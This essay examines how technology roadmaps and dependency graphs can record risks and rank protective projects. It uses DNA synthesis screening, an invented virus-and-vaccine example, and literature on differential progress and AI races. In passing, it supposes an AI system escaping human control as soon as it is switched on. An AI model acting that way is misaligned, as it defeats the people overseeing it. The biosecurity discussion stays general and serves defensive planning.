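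His criteria were whether the process was feasible, useful and usable. Those are sensible tests for a workshop, but a process could pass them all without preventing any failures. Testing whether it prevents them would require comparing the later projects of companies that used it with those of similar companies that did not. *Towards risk-aware roadmapping* (Ilevbare, Probert and Phaal, 2014), published in a management journal the following year, still described a general lack of attention to risk in strategic planning.

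People mapping a dangerous technology could keep most of Ilevbare's process. His devil's advocate looks for reasons an idea might fail, but theirs should assume it succeeds and ask who could get hurt. The organisers would probably also need to invite different people, because a company's engineers and marketing staff may know little about how criminals could use its product or how it would affect a river.

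### Turning the roadmap into a network

A workshop also takes time to organise, and its results go out of date. In *Developing a risk-adaptive technology roadmap*, Jeong, Jang and Yoon (2021) tried to automate much of the work with software. They present their case, driver-assistance technology for self-driving cars, as one from artificial intelligence.

They began by collecting 13,032 documents about the future from the websites Kurzweil, *MIT Technology Review* and NextBigFuture. They sorted the documents into 180 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together. Each topic represented a possible future event. They estimated its likelihood from the recent growth in the use of its keywords, and its impact from how positive or negative the language was. Seven topics had high priority: climate change, cloud computing, space and aircraft, cryptocurrency,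 the Internet of Things, voice recognition and energy.

Jeong and colleagues count voice recognition as a risk because they use the word for any event that could affect the future, for better or worse. That definition makes sense for a company that doesn't want to miss an opportunity, but it is less useful for safety. The growth of a keyword is also a poor guide to whether something will happen, because it shows only that people are writing more about the subject. The tone of an article is an equally poor guide to how many people could be hurt. And the method can't find a possible accident that nobody has written about.

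The next step was to turn an existing roadmap into a Bayesian network. Like a technology tree, a Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph, but each node also has a set of possible states, such as low, medium and high, and a table of conditional probabilities. The table gives the chance of each state for every combination of states in the nodes that feed into that node.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a carmaker's pedestrian detector has a 60 per cent chance of being ready by 2030. If it is ready, the company has a 70 per cent chance of entering the market for self-driving cars, and if it isn't, a 20 per cent chance. The overall chance of entering the market is

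0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

If a new law encourages research and raises the chance that the detector will be ready to 80 per cent, the chance of entering the market rises to

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

Planners can also reason backwards. If there is no new law and the company enters the market, the chance that the detector was ready rises from 60 per cent to 84 per cent (0.42 ÷ 0.50), because a company with a working detector is more likely to enter.

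Jeong and colleagues' network included seven technologies, the products that used them and two markets, one for cars at Level 3 of automation and one for cars at Level 4. They estimated the probabilities from documents instead of asking experts. For the technologies, they used patent data such as the number of applications and citations. They then connected four of the events to the network: climate change, cloud computing, voice recognition and the Internet of Things. Adding them did not change the chance of entering the Level 3 market.

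Jeong and colleagues then assumed that all four risk events had happened and that entry into both markets was certain, and looked at what changed elsewhere. Three technologies became more likely: pedestrian and object detection, cooperative adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Four became less likely: autonomous emergency braking, pedestrian collision warning, lane detection and emergency driver assistance. They attribute these changes to the risk events, but because they also treated market entry as certain, their procedure can't show how much of each change came from the events. In the invented example above, learning that the company had entered the market changed the estimate for the detector without any risk event.

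The last step was to find new routes through the roadmap. For three of the four technologies that had become less likely, they looked for words shared by documents about the technology and documents about the event. Climate change led them to platooning, in which vehicles follow closely behind a leader to reduce wind resistance and save energy. They added it as an option to develop with emergency braking. The other three events led them to smart contracts, which would let a car pay for its own parking. The final roadmap has decision points where a company can choose one of these options if the event occurs.

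Experts with three to five years at an automotive company thought the roadmap's overall direction was right. Jeong and colleagues also searched for news and patents from the following two years and found, among other things, 13 patents on platooning. These results are weak support, because a search for signs that a technology is developing will usually find some. The researchers acknowledge that the method still needs to be validated in practice and that it leaves out a company's costs, staff and abilities.

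Their case also shows that a careful analysis of plan risk can leave out technology risk. Emergency braking and pedestrian collision warning are safety technologies that reduce the number of people cars hit, and both became less likely in the calculation. A safety planner would want to know how many more people might die as a result, but the network links technologies to products and markets and has no node for collisions.

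Adding a harm to the network as a node is mathematically possible, but its probability table is hard to fill. If the harm depends on five other nodes, each of which can be low, medium or high, the table needs 3^5 = 243 rows. Accident records could fill some of those rows for car crashes, but for a harm that has never happened, somebody would have to guess them all, and the network would then produce precise results from those guesses.

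### Work that comes closer to technology risk

Risk assessors have studied accidents and their consequences for decades, but they usually start once a system exists or has a detailed design. Technology foresight starts much earlier but often leaves out harm. In *Integrating future-oriented technology analysis and risk assessment methodologies*, Koivisto, Wessberg and colleagues (2009) wanted to join the two fields so that risk assessors would look further ahead and foresight projects would routinely include risk assessment.

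They drew on projects at VTT, a Finnish research centre. One assessed risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks. Another dealt with climate change, and a third with the opportunities and risks of starting new businesses. The infrastructure project is the closest to technology risk, because the public suffers when such systems fail. The business project is mostly about plan risk.

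Koivisto and colleagues compared the projects by four choices in their design. All four would matter to anyone adding technology risk to a roadmap:

- **Information or action.** A project can aim to inform people or to produce a result that someone will act on. A list of hazards is of limited use if no one has to respond to it.
- **One view of the future or several.** A company may need its staff to agree on a plan. With a rare catastrophe, the one person who disagrees may have seen something that the others missed.
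- **Many participants or few.** A small group of specialists can work quickly and keep secrets. A larger one can include the people who would be exposed to the harm.
- **Fixed or autonomous management.** The organisers can settle the process in advance, or participants can change it as they learn. A group that finds an unexpected hazard needs enough freedom to follow it up.

The paper proposes combining foresight and risk assessment tools as modules, so that each project can use the ones it needs. The design is sensible, but case projects can't show whether the combination catches harms that either field alone would have missed.

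*Foresight Study on the Risk Governance of New Technologies* (Read, Kass and colleagues, 2014) mapped how Europe governed nanotechnology and then developed four plausible scenarios for the future. A nanotechnology roadmap would normally show the steps toward a new material, while this study covered the arrangements for keeping such materials safe. Both belong in a risk record, because the success of a mitigation that relies on a regulator depends on how effective the regulator is when the technology arrives.

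Published technology trees do not go as far. Foresight's description of its AI tree mentions capabilities, challenges, solutions and the groups working on them, but no nodes for hazards. A challenge blocks progress toward the goal, so it is closer to a plan risk. Some challenges are also hazards. For example, if groups of learning agents become selfish, researchers will have trouble building a cooperative AI ecosystem, and the agents could do damage if a company deployed them anyway. A reader who sees only "challenge" can't tell whether failing to solve it would leave people without a useful system or with a dangerous one.

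Many of the tree's solutions are already mitigations, since the tree is about secure AI. A mapmaker could make them much more useful for safety by linking each to the harm it is meant to prevent. Readers could then look for harms with no solution, or solutions that address no particular harm.

NASA has made graphs that do include hazards. *Causal diagramming for assessing human system risk in spaceflight* describes directed acyclic graphs for 30 spaceflight risks. Hazards are orange, contributing factors are blue, and effects on the mission are black. Because the graphs use standard terms, analysts could join all 30 at their shared nodes to form one draft network, but it was too complex to interpret by hand. Mapmakers who add hazards to a large technology tree can expect the same problem, and will probably need software that shows a reader one harm at a time.

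### What a risk record could contain

Jeong and colleagues mention a useful starting point, a definition of risk that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981. It breaks risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. To help people reduce the risk, a record must also include who could cause the harm, what could prevent it, and who is responsible for preventing it.

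The record below is an illustration, not an established format or an expert assessment. It covers DNA synthesis, the chemical production of DNA with a chosen sequence. Researchers order such DNA from specialist suppliers for work on medicines, vaccines and many other things, but someone could also try to order DNA that would help to make a dangerous pathogen. Order screening means that the supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is before making anything.

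| Field | Illustrative entry for DNA synthesis |
|---|---|
| Harm | An outbreak caused by a pathogen that someone made with synthetic DNA |
| Who could cause it | A person or group that intends harm, or a laboratory that makes a mistake |
| Prerequisites | All of: knowledge of the sequence, the DNA itself, suitable equipment and advanced laboratory skills |
| Likelihood and its basis | Low in any one year; expert judgement, because there are too few cases to count |
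| Mitigation | Suppliers screen orders and customers |
| Readiness of the mitigation | In routine use at many suppliers, but not at all of them |
| Owner | Each supplier for its own orders; a regulator for the minimum standard |
| Review date | In 12 months, or sooner if a new way to obtain DNA becomes available |

Each entry should describe the harm specifically enough for someone to tell whether it has happened. "Misuse" is too vague, because it could mean anything from a patent dispute to a pandemic. The entry should also include a rough estimate of how large the harm could be, if anyone has a defensible one.

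The prerequisites show where people could intervene. An attacker needs all four, so removing any one of them would prevent this harm. A longer list gives defenders more ways to prevent it, as long as each prerequisite is really necessary. The record has to be updated because the prerequisites can change. If better equipment makes advanced laboratory skills less important, the risk goes up even though DNA synthesis itself has not changed.

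A likelihood is almost useless unless the map also records its basis. "One per cent a year" could come from a count of past accidents, a model or one person's guess, and readers should trust these to very different degrees. Ilevbare distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. More research can reduce only the second. If experts' estimates range from 0.01 to 5 per cent because nobody has studied the question, the most useful next step may be to study it.

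The readiness field should record how well a mitigation works when people use it and what share of the relevant cases it covers. Order screening could be at level 9 on NASA's scale and still protect few people if most suppliers didn't use it. Similarly, seat belts were a mature technology long before most drivers wore them.

The owner is the person or organisation that has to act if the recorded risk gets worse. A company roadmap normally has someone who can take on this role, such as the manager who commissioned it, but a public technology tree often doesn't. Its makers can name a supplier or a regulator as the owner, but that doesn't mean either has agreed to act. Without an owner, probably nobody will notice when the review date passes.

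Some entries could help an attacker, so their authors may have to keep parts of the record private.

### When one node's safety depends on another

This record works well as long as suppliers are the only source of synthetic DNA. But a benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so an attacker with access to one can avoid supplier screening. The entry for DNA synthesis could remain accurate about suppliers while the screening it describes became less and less useful.

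Suppose that screening stops a share *s* of dangerous attempts to buy DNA from suppliers, and that a share *b* of would-be attackers can use a benchtop machine with no safeguards. If everyone who has such a machine uses it, the share of all attempts that screening stops is

*s* × (1 − *b*).

With *s* at 90 per cent and no benchtop machines, screening stops 90 per cent of attempts. That share falls to 63 per cent if 30 per cent of attackers have access to a machine, and to 45 per cent if half do, even though the suppliers' screening works as well as before.

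Manufacturers could build screening into the machines. If this stopped a share *m* of attempts to misuse them, the total would be

*s* × (1 − *b*) + *m* × *b*.

With *s* at 90 per cent, *b* at 30 per cent and *m* at 60 per cent, the safeguards would stop 81 per cent of attempts. Perfect screening by suppliers, with no safeguards on the machines, would stop only 70 per cent. A funder who read only the record for suppliers could not tell that adding a mediocre safeguard to the machines would stop more attempts than perfecting the suppliers' screening.

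On the map, ordering from a supplier and using a benchtop machine are alternative routes to a node that could be called "obtain synthetic DNA" and labeled "any of". The harm and its likelihood belong at that node, since the attacker needs the DNA and can use it from either source. The mitigations belong on the separate routes, so that a reader could see that one has a safeguard and the other doesn't.

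### Which risks belong where

Some risks fit on a single node. They come from the technology itself, largely regardless of who uses it, and changing the technology or how people handle it can reduce them. For example, the van's battery can catch fire, and a chemical used in its production may poison factory workers. Engineers can test for these things, the manufacturer can be the risk's owner, and accident records will eventually replace guesses about likelihood. AI developers attempt something similar when they attach safeguards to a capability threshold, although the harm from a model also depends on who gets to use it.

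Other risks exist only when people combine technologies. For the hospitals that trained a model together, sabotage became harder to notice only when they added secure multi-party computation to federated learning. Separate risk records for the two techniques could both miss this risk, so it belongs in a new hazard node with arrows from both techniques.

Mapmakers can look for such hazards by starting with a serious harm and working backward, as they do with a goal. They would ask what someone would need in order to cause an outbreak or black out a city, continue until they reached nodes already on the map, and record the hazard where the routes met. This is more practical than checking every combination, because a map with 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, most of them harmless. Working backward will find only the harms that someone thinks of, which is one reason to invite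 people from outside the field.

Other risks depend mainly on who holds the technology. When the Royal National Lifeboat Institution planned for drones, it could have recorded the chance that one would fall on a swimmer or collide with a helicopter. The charity could reduce both risks through training and better equipment. But a smuggler or terrorist could use a similar drone, and nothing the charity did to its own drones would prevent that.

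The number of holders matters here as much as their intentions. Each new holder raises the chance that at least one of them will cause serious harm, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. A record for this kind of risk therefore has to include an estimate of how many people have the technology and how quickly it is spreading, and mapmakers have to revise the record even if the technology itself hasn't changed. The mitigations are usually licences, customer checks and export controls, so the owner will normally have to be a government, or several governments acting together.

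## How does a map show what should be developed first?

To rank projects with a technology tree, a planner estimates how long each node will take and works out when the danger and the protection against it will arrive. The planner then recalculates both dates for each project that someone could fund. The most useful project is the one that most reduces the time spent exposed to the danger without protection, per dollar, and it may be several steps away from the protection in the tree.

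### What counts as arrival

The length of the period of vulnerability, or the gap for short, is

max(0, arrival of protection − arrival of danger).

The formula's result never goes below zero because early protection against one danger cannot make up for late protection against another. If a vaccine for one disease comes two years early and a vaccine for a second disease comes two years late, people still have no protection against the second disease for two years.

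A protection works once enough people use it, which can be long after its invention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "patch lag" in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years or even decades. Some can't stop their systems to install a patch, some depend on old software that a newer version would break, and some bought their software from a developer that has since gone out of business. A map that marked the protection as starting when the patch was released would miss most of the exposure.

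The danger begins as soon as anyone who could do harm with the technology develops it, but the protection is often not complete until the last important user adopts it. The gap between the two dates therefore tends to be longer than a comparison of two laboratories would suggest.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important changes in AI capability with the time needed to assess and respond to each one. Even if these estimates are correct and the response takes longer, people may still be protected because existing restrictions cover the new behaviour or the developer holds the system back until new controls are ready. A planner should therefore check what current safeguards cover before recording a gap. Cryptographers make a similar comparison, known as Mosca's inequality, when they decide how soon to replace encryption that quantum computers could break.

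### A worked example

Suppose A is a cheap machine for assembling DNA and B is a way to use it to make a dangerous virus. C is a vaccine that factories can adapt to any new virus, and E is a faster way to grow the vaccine's ingredients. The technologies and numbers are invented.

| Node | Needs | Time once its prerequisites are ready | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shared tool | nothing further | 3 years | year 3 |
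| B, dangerous capability | A | 2 years | year 5 |
| E, enabling method | nothing further | 4 years | year 4 |
| C, defence | A and E | 3 years | year 7 |

Work on the vaccine has to wait until E is ready in year 4, so the vaccine arrives in year 7, two years after the virus. The next table shows how this gap changes if people speed up or slow down only one node.

| Change | B arrives | C arrives | Gap |
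|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 5 | year 7 | 2 years |
| A one year faster | year 4 | year 7 | 3 years |
| E one year faster | year 5 | year 6 | 1 year |
| E two years faster | year 5 | year 6 | 1 year |
| C two years faster | year 5 | year 5 | none |
| A one year slower | year 6 | year 7 | 1 year |
| A two years slower | year 7 | year 8 | 1 year |

Speeding up the DNA machine (A) makes things worse, even though the vaccine depends on it. The virus arrives a year sooner, but the vaccine does not, because it still has to wait for E. In project management terms, A has a year of slack on the route to the vaccine (it could be a year late without delaying the vaccine) but none on the route to the virus.

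If researchers save a year on E, the vaccine arrives a year earlier. Saving a second year doesn't bring it forward any further, because the vaccine also needs A, which would not be ready yet. Delay has the same limit. Slowing A by one year uses up its slack and narrows the gap between the virus and the vaccine, but slowing it by a second year postpones both equally.

Suppose the vaccine's last three years consist of one year of research and two years of trials, manufacturing and distribution. A map that counted only research would put the vaccine in year 5, the same year as the virus, and would show no gap. Anyone who wants to save two years on C should probably look first at trials and manufacturing, which take most of the time.

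### Shared prerequisites and "dual use"

A is a shared prerequisite, because the protective and the dangerous technology both need it. Alignment researchers sometimes call a technology "dual use" if it is an important prerequisite of both good and bad later technologies, even if it would be harmless or useless on its own. More commonly, the term describes a technology that people can use directly for both good and harm, such as nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or bombs. In AI, people also use it for research that improves both a system's abilities and its alignment.

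Whether a technology is good or bad in this sense depends on other people. It is good if having it today, without having to develop it, would make a safe outcome more likely, given what everyone else is likely to do next. The DNA machine might be good in a world where nobody wanted to make viruses. It might also become good once researchers had finished E, so a funder cannot permanently label it good or bad.

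The effect of speeding up a shared prerequisite depends on which branch it is delaying. The table below shows all three possibilities, using a slightly changed version of the worked example. F is an extra prerequisite of the virus, and F takes three years.

| Situation | What A is delaying | Gap now | Gap if A is one year faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| E takes 4 years | only the virus | 2 years | 3 years |
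| E takes 2 years | the virus and the vaccine | 1 year | 1 year |
| E takes 2 years, and the virus also needs F | only the vaccine | 1 year | none |

A funder who refuses to pay for anything that a dangerous technology also needs will therefore miss some good projects, such as the one in the last row. But the funder needs to know about F to recognise that project, and people developing something dangerous may not publish its prerequisites.

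Automating AI research could be a shared prerequisite on a very large scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that automation could speed up research on both capabilities and safety, and could affect whether offensive capabilities arrive before the defences against them. Safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, and a machine that improves its work by checking a score has less to guide it when nobody can define the score. Some of the resulting capabilities would also be dual use, since a system that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them.

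The post *Dual-useness is a ratio* argues against sorting research into just two groups, safety and capabilities. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers and which the post counts as both. The post says the fair criticism of this method is that it speeds up AI a great deal for the amount of alignment it provides, because it helps mainly with the kind of alignment that companies need to sell a product. A ratio is more useful than a yes or no when a funder has to compare two projects. But it describes only the project itself, and the table above shows that the same year saved on A can help, harm or do nothing depending on the rest of the map.

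### When the dates are uncertain

The worked example treats every date as known. Suppose instead that the defence will arrive in year 5, and that the danger will arrive in either year 3 or year 7, with equal chance. The danger's average date is year 5, the same as the defence's, so a planner who compares averages will find no gap. But half the time the danger comes two years early, and half the time there is no gap. The expected gap is

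½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 year.

Comparing average dates misses this because a danger that arrives late doesn't offset the exposure from one that arrives early. More uncertainty increases the expected gap. If the danger could come in year 1 or year 9, its average date is still year 5, but the expected gap rises to two years. A planner should therefore calculate the gap for each combination of dates and average the results.

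This also gives a simple way to value a small improvement. Bringing the defence forward by a year helps only if the danger would have come first, so it shortens the expected gap by about one year times the chance of that. In the original case, the chance is a half, so moving the defence from year 5 to year 4 reduces the expected gap from one year to six months.

A planner can also misjudge the gap between a danger and its defence when both depend on the same tool. Suppose each takes two years once the tool is ready, and the tool is equally likely to take two years or six. Both will arrive in year 4 or both in year 8, so there is never a gap. A planner who treats the two dates as independent will assign a one in four chance to the danger arriving in year 4 and the defence in year 8, a gap of four years, and will therefore report an expected gap of one year. To avoid this error, the planner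 should choose the tool's duration once in each simulation trial and use it for both branches.

### Is a longer gap always worse?

The length of the gap is a good measure if the danger builds up over time. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* calls such a danger a state risk. The chance that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth, for example, grows with every year that nobody can deflect it. If terrorists have a 10 per cent chance each year of releasing the virus, the chance of at least one release is 10 per cent over a one-year gap, 19 per cent over two years and 27 per cent over three.

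A step risk comes from the transition itself. If an AI system could escape human control as soon as someone switched it on, a defence that came a week later would be as useless as one that came ten years later. For a step risk, a planner should look at the chance that the danger arrives before the defence.

The two measures can lead to different decisions. In the example where the danger arrives in year 3 or year 7, moving the defence from year 5 to year 4 halves the expected gap, which is worth paying for if the danger is a state risk. But the chance that the danger arrives first is still one half, so for a pure step risk the spending achieves nothing unless it gets the defence ready by year 3.

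State risk also provides an argument for speeding up everything. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to argue that faster progress in all sectors can lower the chance that a technological catastrophe ever occurs, even if it raises the risk in the short run. The paper gives two reasons: society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. It acknowledges exceptions, including sufficiently extreme policy failures.

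If every step in the worked example took half as long, the virus would arrive in year 2.5 and the vaccine in year 3.5, so the gap would shrink from two years to one. But if research doubled in speed while trials, manufacturing and distribution still took two years, the virus would arrive in year 2.5 and the vaccine in year 4.5, and the gap would still be two years. The benefit of general acceleration therefore depends on whether the slow human parts of protection speed up too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives a reason to doubt that they will, since institutions already need years to understand and respond to a new technology.

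### Other measures of differential progress

*Safety regulators* (Shovelain, 2020) lists several other ways people have discussed differential technological development. Some compare rates of progress, and others compare the work that remains. Some want people to implement the safe technology before the unsafe one. Others look at who is likely to have a capability, and try to keep the power to do harm away from people who want to do it. This last approach is about the spread of a technology more than the order of research.

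Rates are the easiest to observe, but they don't account for how much work remains on each side. Suppose researchers complete 12 units of work a year on a protection and 10 on the danger, a ratio of 1.2 in the protection's favour. If 96 units remain for the protection and 50 for the danger, the protection will take eight years and the danger five, so the danger will arrive three years before the protection.

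A ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities has a similar weakness, because it can't show whether each new attack has a defence that works against it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents a model in which large organisations get new capabilities before small ones. If defenders can use the newest science and the attackers are small groups limited to older science, the ratio is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*, where *g* is the growth rate of science and *T* is how many years the small groups are behind. With a lag of 20 years, raising growth from 2 to 4 per cent increases this factor from about 1.5 to 2.2. Faster science therefore improves the ratio, but it also gives the attackers new capabilities sooner, and one attack without a working defence may be enough to cause a disaster.

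*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) develops the measure based on remaining work. It compares the research still needed for a "friendly" AI, with values that humans would favour, with the research still needed for any general AI. The paper assumes that if the research threshold for general AI is reached first, the resulting AI will be unfriendly. In one example, friendly AI needs 2,000 more units of research and general AI needs 200, so the ratio is 10. A project helps if it produces more than 10 units of friendly AI research for every unit of general AI research it reveals.

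By this test, a mathematics paper that produces 11 units for every unit it reveals is worthwhile, because it leaves 1,989 and 199 units and lowers the ratio slightly. A simulation of a rat that produces only 6 raises the ratio, so research can contribute to safety and still make matters worse. However, nobody knows how to count the units, and Gooen and Shovelain say they have not defined them precisely.

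Adding up the remaining work can also mislead because some of it can happen in parallel. In the worked example, the vaccine needs ten years of work in total (A, E and C) and the virus needs five (A and B), a ratio of 2. A funder can save either three years on E or two years on C.

| Project | Work left for the vaccine | Work left for the virus | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years | 2.0 | 2 years |
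| Save three years on E | 7 years | 5 years | 1.4 | 1 year |
| Save two years on C | 8 years | 5 years | 1.6 | none |

A funder who wants the lowest ratio will choose E, but only the project on C closes the gap. Two of the three years saved on E are wasted because the vaccine has to wait for A anyway.

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* makes a related point about AI, centered on serial depth, the number of research steps that people must take one after another. It argues that friendly AI will probably depend more on mathematics and insight, while developers could more easily assemble an unfriendly one from many separate pieces. If so, hiring more researchers will speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI, because people can work on separate pieces at the same time.

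A reader of Gooen and Shovelain's paper raised another problem. Safety research might show how to make a sufficiently capable AI friendly, but researchers couldn't use that solution until they had developed the capability. Developers would then have to have the dangerous capability for a while without using it unsafely. A single arrow in a dependency graph can show that the solution depends on the capability, while the ratio does not.

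Convergence's *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* uses two coordinates, how close the world is to a stably good outcome and how close it is to a stably bad one, which keeps more information than a single number would. Actions change the possible paths between these outcomes, but a funder would still need something like the dependency graph to work out how a particular project changes the path.

The simplest rule is to develop safe technology before unsafe technology, and this is the right rule for a step risk. It doesn't help when the safe technology can't come first, because a delay of one year after the unsafe technology breaks the rule just as a delay of twenty does.

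### Shovelain's "safety regulators"

Shovelain's own proposal is about how technologies control one another. He uses "capacity" for a technology, resource or plan that lets people change the world, and he illustrates how a capacity typically develops with electricity. At first, people cannot generate it. Then they can produce sparks but don't know how to use them. Later they can bring electricity into homes, though it sometimes starts fires or kills someone. Finally, insulation and fuses make it safe for most uses.

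He calls capacities such as fuses "safety regulators" because they control the harmful effects of other capacities. A capacity is "available" when people have everything they need to implement it. It is "unlocked" only if implementing it would also be safe and beneficial, given the technologies that already exist. His rule is to implement unlocked capacities. If a capacity is locked, people should first implement a safety regulator for it or choose something else. With nuclear energy, for example, people learned to control a chain reaction before they used one.

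The rule works without dates, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate them. It also requires a specific causal link between the protection and the harm, so a general claim that a project "helps safety" isn't enough.

Shovelain admits that the rule is greedy, meaning that it tests only whether the next step is an improvement. It therefore rules out a temporary harm that would lead to a better result later. It also doesn't show which of several unlocked capacities to choose, and a capacity may stop being safe when people implement another one.

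In the worked example, the DNA machine is harmless at first, so Shovelain's rule would allow it. If everyone followed the rule, nobody would develop the virus until the vaccine was ready, and there would be no gap. But if other people ignore the rule, the machine lets them start on the virus in year 3. A cautious funder using the gap calculation would therefore work on E first and leave the machine alone. The two methods' recommendations differ only because they rest on different assumptions about other people.

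*Optimal Development Path* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) provides some evidence of how far a greedy order can fall short of the best one. It tests a software-planning rule that picks, from the tasks whose prerequisites are finished, the one with the least effort and risk for its value. The rule ignores what a task makes possible later. Orders were scored on how early they placed valuable tasks. On artificial graphs with about one prerequisite per task, the rule achieved 97.8 per cent of the best possible score with 12 tasks but only 94.2 per cent with 100. Adding a bonus for the value of newly available tasks raised the 100-task figure to 98.3 per cent.

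They then reconstructed 373 periods of work from 21 open-source software projects. The tasks had only 0.12 recorded prerequisites each on average, and the simple rule achieved 99.8 per cent of the best score. The bonuses made the order worse in 44 to 59 per cent of cases. Looking ahead therefore seems more useful when a map has many dependencies. Technology trees are closer to the artificial graphs. The historical tree described in Asterisk, for example, has about 1.1 recorded connections per technology.

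The study can't show how greedy rules affect safety, because its score counts every finished task as a benefit. On a map that includes dangers, the best order may leave some available steps undone.

Readers of *Safety regulators* raised two other objections. The first was that people usually learn which safety measures they need by getting hurt, so it is unclear how they would know what to regulate. Learning this way can work for electric shocks but not for a disaster that humanity might not survive. The second was that it can be hard to tell where a regulator begins. For example, a safe bridge is simply a better bridge, and it is hard to identify a separate part that makes it safe.

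### What the calculation leaves out

The gap is measured in years, but a year of exposure to one danger can be far worse than a year of exposure to another. Suppose one danger has a gap of two years and a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people, so the expected number of deaths over the gap is about 20,000. A second danger has a gap of six years and a 10 per cent chance each year of killing a thousand people, so the expected number is about 600. A funder who ranked them by gap alone would start with the second, even though the first has far more expected deaths.

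The calculation also ignores what people lose when a useful technology is delayed. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, warns that differential progress is not the same as doing good. Slowing a technology with a tiny risk and large benefits could reduce risk and still be a mistake. In the worked example, slowing the DNA machine by a year shortens the gap by a year. If the virus has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 100,000 people, this saves about 1,000 lives on average. If the machine would have led to medicines that saved 3,000 lives in that year, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

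Rivals can also undo a delay. Suppose the leading laboratory agrees to hold back the virus research until year 7, when the vaccine will be ready. If a second laboratory can finish the research in year 6, a year before the vaccine, the first may decide that its restraint was pointless. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a "race-to-the-bottom" in which states deploy risky technologies early because they expect a competitor to benefit if they don't. A related analysis, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, models when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. The lagging state waits until it has caught up if the two states are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. If they are very hostile and it is close behind, it is willing to sacrifice safety to gain an advantage. After any agreement to slow down, a planner should therefore re-estimate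 when the danger will arrive, taking into account how those who did not sign will react.

Doing a separate calculation for each danger can also make the overall position look better than it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses doubt that accelerating defences can succeed on its own, because it would require effective ones in every relevant domain. If ten defences each have an independent 90 per cent chance of arriving in time, the chance that all ten will is only 35 per cent.

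For the same reason, delay helps only up to a point. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year before superintelligent AI might reduce total risk by allowing more alignment research, but that a delay of hundreds of years probably would not. Each further year of research would help less, while another dangerous technology could still appear. Delay stops being worthwhile when another year would add more risk from other sources than alignment research could remove.

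Finally, the calculation takes for granted that everyone agrees which technologies are protective, and often they don't.

### How a funder could use it

A funder can still use the calculation to compare projects that address the same danger, because the harm is then the same size for each. Suppose that saving a year on E costs $10 million and saving a year on C costs $25 million. The cheapest way to close the two-year gap is to save one year on each, for $35 million. Saving two years on C would cost $50 million, while saving two years on E would cost only $20 million but leave a one-year gap.

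Funding priority is different from order in time. Nobody can finish C before E, but a funder can start preparing trials and factories for C now. If those preparations take several years, waiting until E is ready would waste the time the project was supposed to save.

The funder should then check how the choice changes under other plausible estimates. Work on E helps only if E is what holds up the vaccine. If there is a 30 per cent chance of that, the expected cost of removing a year of exposure by working on E is $10 million ÷ 0.3, or about $33 million, so C is the better choice at $25 million. At 40 per cent, the two cost the same. A funder who doesn't know the exact chance can still choose between E and C if they are confident about whether it is above or below 40 per cent.

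The cost of speeding up a technology by a year matters as much as its expected arrival date, and Sandberg suggests where that cost might be low. He expects funding to have the most effect on understudied or very tractable technologies, such as those that improve an existing technical core, and he thinks unglamorous work is often a good sign. Early research in a neglected area often produces large gains that later researchers have to work much harder to match. A faster way to grow vaccine ingredients fits these criteria better than a new vaccine that several companies are already racing to develop.

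Convergence Analysis tentatively favours speeding up protective technologies over slowing down dangerous ones, partly because people resist bans and funding cuts. Speeding up protection also requires less cooperation from rivals. A vaccine that arrives a year earlier protects people even if nobody agrees to delay the virus, although funding the DNA machine to get the vaccine sooner may also bring the virus sooner and cancel the gain.

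## Can the people drawing the map tell which branches are safe?

Mapmakers can usually tell whether a technology is safe if it does one thing and its effects are easy to measure. They do much worse when the effects depend on who holds the technology, or on what else exists by the time it arrives. In the worked example, the vaccine was assumed to be protective. On a real map, somebody has to decide whether a technology is protective, often years before it exists, and well-informed people disagree.

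### Nielsen's objection

People often shorten Bostrom's definition to a preference for defence over offence. Nielsen objects that the same technology can look defensive to one person and offensive to another. When Ronald Reagan proposed the "Star Wars" missile shield for the United States, many analysts argued that it would make nuclear war more likely. Neither superpower attacked the other, partly because each expected the other to strike back. A country with a working shield would have less to fear from retaliation, so it might be more willing to strike first, and its rival might do something rash in response.

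Whether a branch is safe can depend on which technologies already exist when it is developed, as with the DNA machine in the worked example. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that the danger from long-range missiles depends partly on whether an effective shield comes before or after many countries have deployed them. If every country already had a shield, there would be no balance of fear to upset.

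Brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a computer, divide people even more sharply. Nielsen has heard some people call them obviously protective, because they could strengthen human thinking and help people keep up with future AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence or dominate the wearer. Much depends on decisions nobody has made yet, such as who will own the devices, how secure they will be and whether there will be open-source versions. "Brain-computer interface" is probably too broad for one node, and devices that only the wearer controls should have a separate node from devices that the manufacturer can alter remotely.

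A government could withhold a vaccine from a group it wanted to harm, or vaccinate its own soldiers and then release the disease. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. Almost anything has some harmful use, so the example does little to undermine the label. The missile shield is more troubling because its harm comes from the protection working as intended.

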